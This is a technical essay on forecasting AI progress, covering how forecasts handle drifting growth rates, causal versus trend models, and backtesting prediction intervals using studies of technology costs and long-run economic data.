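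Making researchers wait to use a new model has a modest effect because they can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. If AI's contribution to research doubles every five months, a 14-day wait lowers that contribution by about 6%, and a 60-day wait lowers it by about 24%. The simulation should treat the wait as a change to the feedback from AI research, whereas the training pause needs only a later release date.

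### How published forecasts treat the growth rate

| Forecast | Main source of uncertainty | Can the growth rate change within one future? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ECI line | Errors in the scores and the fitted line | No |
| Simple uplift model of Lifland and colleagues | Present uplift, its doubling time and the uplift required | No |
| Compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues | One compute projection, with no probabilities attached | Yes, in proportion to compute |
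| AI Futures Model of the AI Futures Project | Parameters drawn once per simulation | Yes, through inputs and AI's help, but not at random |

No published AI forecast appears to estimate a growth rate that drifts over time with its own variance. Forecasters instead make informal adjustments. In December 2025, Lifland moved a forecasting model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because of unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo kept the model's original median but widened the forecast in both directions.

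Another informal method is to measure progress against an earlier scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario their group published in April 2025. Continuing at that pace would put the scenario's rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then adjusted for expected slowdowns in compute and hiring, which a single multiplier can't represent.

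### Causal models and trend lines

A trend line can't predict changes in the causes of the trend. Forecasters can't use one to account for OpenAI's spending plans, estimate the effect of a training pause, or distinguish a one-time boost to research from one that keeps growing. A drift term allows for such changes only by widening the forecast interval. People choosing between policies therefore need a causal model.

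The argument against causal models is that their extra detail may be wrong. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model, Lifland's median for full coding automation moved by three to five years, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence about AI. A bug caused part of the earlier model's error. Tom Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model, also causal, predicted AGI in 2040, but with updated data on compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much simpler extrapolations have held up surprisingly well. In 2001, Shane Legg used the computing power of the brain to estimate a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

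Being right about the causes of progress doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews a March 2025 article that named four drivers of progress and predicted that all of them would continue through 2028. So far they have, but the article's extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026 were too low.

Both approaches also depend on a measure of capability that means the same thing over time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from the ECI. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would affect only the estimated level of capability, not its growth rate, but Naam finds the gap is widening, which would mean AI is improving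 more slowly on real work than on the benchmarks. This is a serious problem for forecasts of when AI will automate research, because they need the growth rate on real work.

A sensible compromise is to base the central path on causes the forecaster can measure, such as compute growth, and to let the remaining growth rate drift. The drift represents whatever the causal model leaves out. With drift, the AI Futures Model in August would have included some futures in which AI's contribution grew faster than any fixed set of parameters made likely. A forecaster can use the model's past errors to judge how much drift to add.

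## Testing the intervals against past data

Backtesting, or hindcasting, checks prediction intervals by making forecasts using only the data available at an earlier date, then counting how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. Unlike the revision tests described earlier, it needs only one forecast of each outcome. It is most useful for showing whether intervals widen at the right speed as the horizon grows. If they don't, the forecaster has probably mistaken trend shifts for annual noise, or the reverse.

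### Running a backtest

1. Choose a past date and discard everything published after it, including later revisions to earlier data.
2. Fit the model to what remains, and record an interval for every horizon of interest.
3. Move the date forward by a year and repeat until the data run out.
4. For each horizon separately, calculate coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals.

Later knowledge can also get in through the choice of models to test, a weakness of Epoch AI's expanding-window test of acceleration.

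Each fit can use all earlier data or only a fixed number of recent years. A fixed window is useful because the forecaster can vary its length. Longer windows give better forecasts if the growth rate is stable, but if the rate keeps shifting, adding older data eventually makes them worse.

Coverage isn't enough on its own, because a very wide interval contains almost everything. The Winkler score penalises both width and misses. For an interval with stated coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

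$$\text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{distance of the outcome outside the interval}$$

and lower is better. If a 90% interval is 1 OOM wide and the outcome is 0.1 OOM above it, the score is 1 + 20 × 0.1, or 3. An interval 1.3 OOM wide that contained the outcome would score 1.3.

### Overlapping forecasts

A five-year forecast made in 2015 and another made in 2016 have four years in common, so one extraordinary year can cause several misses in a row. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, could make 93 ten-year forecasts of economic growth per country, but at most ten that didn't overlap. The measured coverage of a 68% interval would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if all 93 forecasts were independent, and 15 points if there were only ten independent forecasts. The true standard error is between the two,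 probably much closer to 15.

Farmer and Lafond use simulation to account for the overlap between forecasts. They generate artificial histories from the model being tested, with the same number of series and the same lengths as the real data, then make the same overlapping forecasts in each and record the errors. If the real errors fall outside the range that covers 95% of the simulated ones, the model is probably wrong. The same procedure can be used to test the intervals' coverage.

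### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond backtested a random walk with a fixed growth rate on the costs of 53 technologies. For each forecast, they took six yearly observations, averaged the five yearly changes to get the growth rate, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts.

The cost of memory chips is far more erratic than the cost of milk, so the raw errors aren't comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by $\hat K$, the standard deviation of yearly changes estimated from the same window. If the model is right and the shocks are independent, the average squared error after this division is

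$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the horizon in years and $m$ is the number of yearly changes in the window. The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The fraction in front allows for error in $\hat K$. With a five-year window and a ten-year horizon, the two terms are 10 and 20, so a poorly estimated growth rate matters twice as much as all the shocks still to come.

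The real errors grew with the horizon in roughly this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond therefore revised the model so that each year's growth includes that year's shock plus a fraction $\theta$ of the previous year's. With $\theta$ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones from 3 to 20 years ahead. At one and two years, the real errors were larger than predicted but still within the simulated range.

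Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted these errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, a single value had to fit the errors at 20 horizons at once, and it also gave about the right shape for their distribution.

### Evidence for and against trend shifts

These results include the errors caused by the breaks in trend mentioned earlier, so those breaks did not prevent forecasting. Forecast errors also fell as the window lengthened from four years to 16, by about as much as a stable growth rate implies. If growth rates had drifted as much, relative to yearly shocks, as in the compute example (0.08 against 0.15 OOM), a window of only about three years would have given the smallest raw errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the improvement comes from measuring $\hat K$ better, and only technologies with long records allow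 a 16-year window.

The evidence for trend shifts is the large $\theta$ needed to match the long-range errors. When Farmer and Lafond estimated $\theta$ directly from the series, the weighted average was only 0.25. Even that may not reflect real persistence, because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year. Averaging a random walk makes successive changes correlated even when the shocks are independent, which is equivalent to a $\theta$ of about 0.27. So something else made long-range errors larger than the yearly changes suggest, and unmodelled trend shifts are an obvious candidate.

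Lasting shifts would leave a different pattern, though. The table shows the squared errors expected under each explanation, as a multiple of those expected from independent shocks and a fixed growth rate. The figures are approximate and assume a five-year window. The last column uses drift equal to 18% of the yearly shocks, chosen to double the errors at 20 years.

| Years ahead | Correlated shocks ($\theta$ = 0.63) | Drifting growth rate |
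|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The real errors look much more like the middle column. They were already too large at short horizons, and the excess did not keep growing. On average, rare breaks would produce the same pattern as drift, so they don't explain the excess either. Changes in growth that last a few years and then fade would fit the errors, because they act much like correlated shocks.

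The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 could also come from poor estimates, since most of the series have fewer than 25 observations. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) followed up with 51 of the technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that the best-fitting value of the equivalent parameter changed with the window and the longest horizon. They took this as a sign that the process changes over time or that the model is wrong in some other way.

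The choice of technologies probably hides some trend shifts. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled could easily be among the 13, and a forecaster in the middle of the record could not have known to drop it. Even among the remaining 53, actual costs tended to be higher than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

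### Does the result carry over to AI?

The safest lesson for AI is that forecasts should let yearly shocks persist. In the compute example with ten years of data and no drift, setting $\theta$ to 0.63 raises the ten-year standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.89 OOM. The higher figure is a reasonable minimum for someone who expects AI to be as steady as these technologies. Drift of 0.08 OOM a year gives a standard deviation of 1.90 OOM, so using it requires some reason to think AI is less steady than they are.

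Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 30% a year. A chemical whose cost falls 8% a year takes 20 years to become five times cheaper, while training compute grows fivefold in one year. If the number of trend shifts depends on how many doublings have occurred rather than how many years have passed, a 20-year test on chemicals provides little evidence about compute forecasts more than a year ahead.

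Yearly noise may be larger for AI too. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating the noise in a technology's costs to its rate of improvement. Extended to fivefold yearly growth, the curves give yearly shocks of 0.31 and 0.54 OOM, two to four times the 0.15 assumed for compute. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Still, it is a reason to check whether 0.15 is too low before attributing every large surprise to a trend shift.

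The result should apply best to chip performance per dollar, because it is close to what Farmer and Lafond measured. Training compute depends more on spending, and their exploratory work suggested that production volumes depart from exponential growth more systematically than costs do.

### Do better inputs give better forecasts?

Backtests can also compare a trend line with a causal model. Lafond and colleagues tested the experience curve, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They gave the model the actual production figures for the forecast period, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from a simple time trend.

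The likely reason is that cumulative production usually grows along a smooth exponential, so it carries almost the same information as the date. The relation between cost and production is easiest to estimate when production growth varies a lot. AI forecasters have the same difficulty linking capability to compute. If compute growth slows after 2027, the slowdown will test that link much better than the steady years have.

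If a similar result held for AI, analysts would still need causal models to answer policy questions. But a backtest that uses actual compute figures from after the forecast date tests only the link between compute and capability. Testing the full forecast requires forecasting compute as well.

### Longer records from economics

Lunsford and West tested forecasts of averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They used 136 series covering ten economic variables, with up to 18 countries per variable and about 150 years per series. The first fit used 48 years of data. They chose 68% intervals because outcomes rarely fall outside a 90% interval, so testing one would require even longer records.

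The table gives median coverage. The stable series are stock returns and growth in output, productivity, prices, money and population. The persistent series are interest rates, exchange rates and investment as a share of output.

| How the series behaves in the model | Stable, 10 years | Stable, 25 years | Persistent, 10 years | Persistent, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent variation around a fixed average | 50% | 42% | 13% | 9% |
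| Return to a long-run average | 70% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 70% | 72% |

When the series is a growth rate, the top row corresponds to a fixed trend with growth shocks, and the bottom row to a growth rate that drifts without limit. The fixed-trend model gave intervals that were too narrow overall. But for output growth, productivity growth and share returns, which have little correlation from year to year, it did about as well at a ten-year horizon as the better models. Much of the narrowness therefore came from inflation, money and population, whose growth rates drift.

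Assuming too much drift also makes the intervals worse. On the stable series at ten years, the random-walk intervals were 6.6 times as wide as the fixed-average ones, and their Winkler scores were about three times as bad. The mean-reverting model had good coverage with intervals only 1.4 times as wide as the fixed-average ones, and its Winkler scores matched theirs.

No model worked well for both groups, and none was reliable at 50 years. Coverage also varied widely around the medians. For the random walk on persistent series at 25 years, the middle half of the coverage figures ran from 39% to 84%. A forecaster has to know which group a series resembles before choosing a model, and a few years of AI growth rates aren't enough to determine that.

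### Using only the slow movements

Three of Lunsford and West's six models come from Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*. This is the slow-movement method described earlier. Because year-to-year ups and downs can mislead a model about the long run, it reduces a record of $T$ growth rates $x_t$ to its average and a few weighted averages,

$$X_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{j\pi(t-\frac12)}{T}\right)x_t$$

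$X_1$ captures the slowest wave, and higher values of $j$ capture faster ones. Müller and Watson usually keep the first 12, which in 65 years of data retains movements lasting about 11 years or more.

Each $X_j$ averages many observations, so it is approximately normal even if the yearly data are not. If growth varies around a fixed average $\bar x$, the interval for average growth over the next $h$ years is

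$$\bar x \pm t_{12}\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}+\frac{1}{h}}$$

where $s$ is a measure of long-run noise calculated from the 12 waves, and $t_{12}$ comes from the Student distribution with 12 degrees of freedom. The term $1/T$ reflects error in the estimated average, and $1/h$ reflects noise still to come.

The flexible version of the method allows for drift by averaging over different degrees of persistence. On Lunsford and West's stable series, its 68% intervals had median coverage of 73% at ten years and 67% at 25, close to that of the simpler mean-reverting model. On the persistent series, coverage was only 56% at ten years and 39% at 25.

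The more cautious version widens the intervals until they have the stated coverage for every kind of persistence considered. Müller and Watson tested both versions on simulated growth with sudden trend shifts, forecasting about 32 years ahead from 65 years of data. When large shifts happened once a decade on average, the ordinary 90% intervals contained the actual outcome 85% of the time, and the cautious ones 90%. So intervals can stay at or near their stated coverage despite trend shifts, without the forecaster having to identify when the shifts happened, provided that future shifts resemble past ones.

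Müller and Watson used daily financial data to get enough real tests. They forecast the average over six months from the previous year of observations, a long horizon relative to the record. For US Treasury bill rates, this gave 115 non-overlapping forecasts. Nominal 90% intervals that assumed a stable average contained the actual result 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary version and 85% for the cautious version. For share returns, all three versions contained it within 3 percentage points of 90% of the time.

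Their forecast of US economic growth from the end of 1946 shows that an interval can contain the actual outcome and still be too wide. Based on growth since 1901, the fixed-average formula gives a 67% interval of 0.1 to 3.7% a year for the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%, well inside that range, so the forecast passes a test of coverage. But annual growth varied much less after the war, even though its average hardly changed, and an interval based on post-war noise would have been 1.3 to 2.4%.

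### What pooling can and can't add

If one record is too short, many can be combined. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) does this for income per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. In their model, each country's income is a common global trend plus a deviation that fades very slowly. The global growth rate can drift but eventually returns to an average.

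Pooling usually made the intervals for individual countries considerably narrower. It also removed some absurd forecasts, such as the one from extending South Korea's own record, in which its income per person is more than six times that of the United States in a century. That forecast is so high because nothing in South Korea's record brings its growth back towards the rate in the rest of the world.

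Using data from 113 countries did not help estimate the drift in the global growth rate, because the countries all share one global trend and their records contain only one history of its shifts. The estimated size of the drift was almost the same as the prior, and the results depended on the choice of prior. The 67% interval for average global growth over the next 100 years ran from 0.9 to 2.7% a year.

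The backtests had the same limit. Forecasts made in 1977, 1987 and 1997 could be checked against 113 country outcomes at each horizon, but they included only six forecasts of the global trend, most of which overlapped. The country forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic, and about half the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. Those from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably accurate.

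Pooling data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could improve estimates of how far one developer tends to get ahead, and for how long. But all three buy from the same chip industry and copy each other's methods, so their records provide little independent evidence about how often the shared trend shifts.

### Diagnosing a failed backtest

The pattern of errors across horizons can suggest what to change.

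| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Good one-year coverage, poor five-year coverage | Drift too small, or error in today's growth rate left out | Raise the drift variance; draw the growth rate once per path |
| Poor one-year coverage, good five-year coverage | Annual noise too small, with too much drift making up for it | Re-estimate measurement error and growth shocks first |
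| One-year intervals too wide, five-year coverage good | Long-run uncertainty treated as annual noise | Move variance from growth shocks to the growth rate |
| Errors too large by about the same factor from a few years ahead onwards | Growth shocks that persist for a year or two | Allow correlated shocks |
| Good one-year coverage, almost no misses at ten years | Drift too large, or growth returns to an average | Lower the drift variance or add mean reversion |
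| Shorter fitting windows forecast better | The growth rate has shifted | Give recent years more weight |
| Several misses in a row, all on one side | One trend shift counted repeatedly | Count it as one event, and compare with simulations |
| Good coverage, but poor Winkler scores | Intervals too wide, or too slow to narrow in calm periods | Let the noise level change over time |
| Good results only with today's version of the data | Later revisions leaked into the test | Repeat with archived data |

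If the forecaster changes the model until it passes the backtest, the backtest becomes another way of fitting the model to old data. If possible, the forecaster should hold back some starting dates or technologies for a final check.

### How few tests AI data allow

The next table counts forecasts that don't overlap, after setting aside some years for the first fit.

| Series | Record | First fit | One-year tests | Five-year tests | Ten-year tests |
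|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2010–2026 | 5 years | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| METR time horizon | 2019–2026 | 2 years | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023–2026 | 1 year | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These are upper limits, and they ignore missing data and changes of method.

Two five-year tests of compute forecasts can't show much about whether the intervals are wide enough. Suppose the growth rate drifts by 0.08 OOM a year, but a forecaster with ten years of data assumes it is fixed. The forecaster's five-year 90% intervals would contain the outcome about 58% of the time, yet both outcomes would still fall inside them about a third of the time.

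If an interval passed when at least eight of ten independent outcomes fell inside it, a sound 90% interval would pass 93% of the time and the faulty one only 14% of the time. Ten such tests at a five-year horizon require 50 years of data after the first fit.
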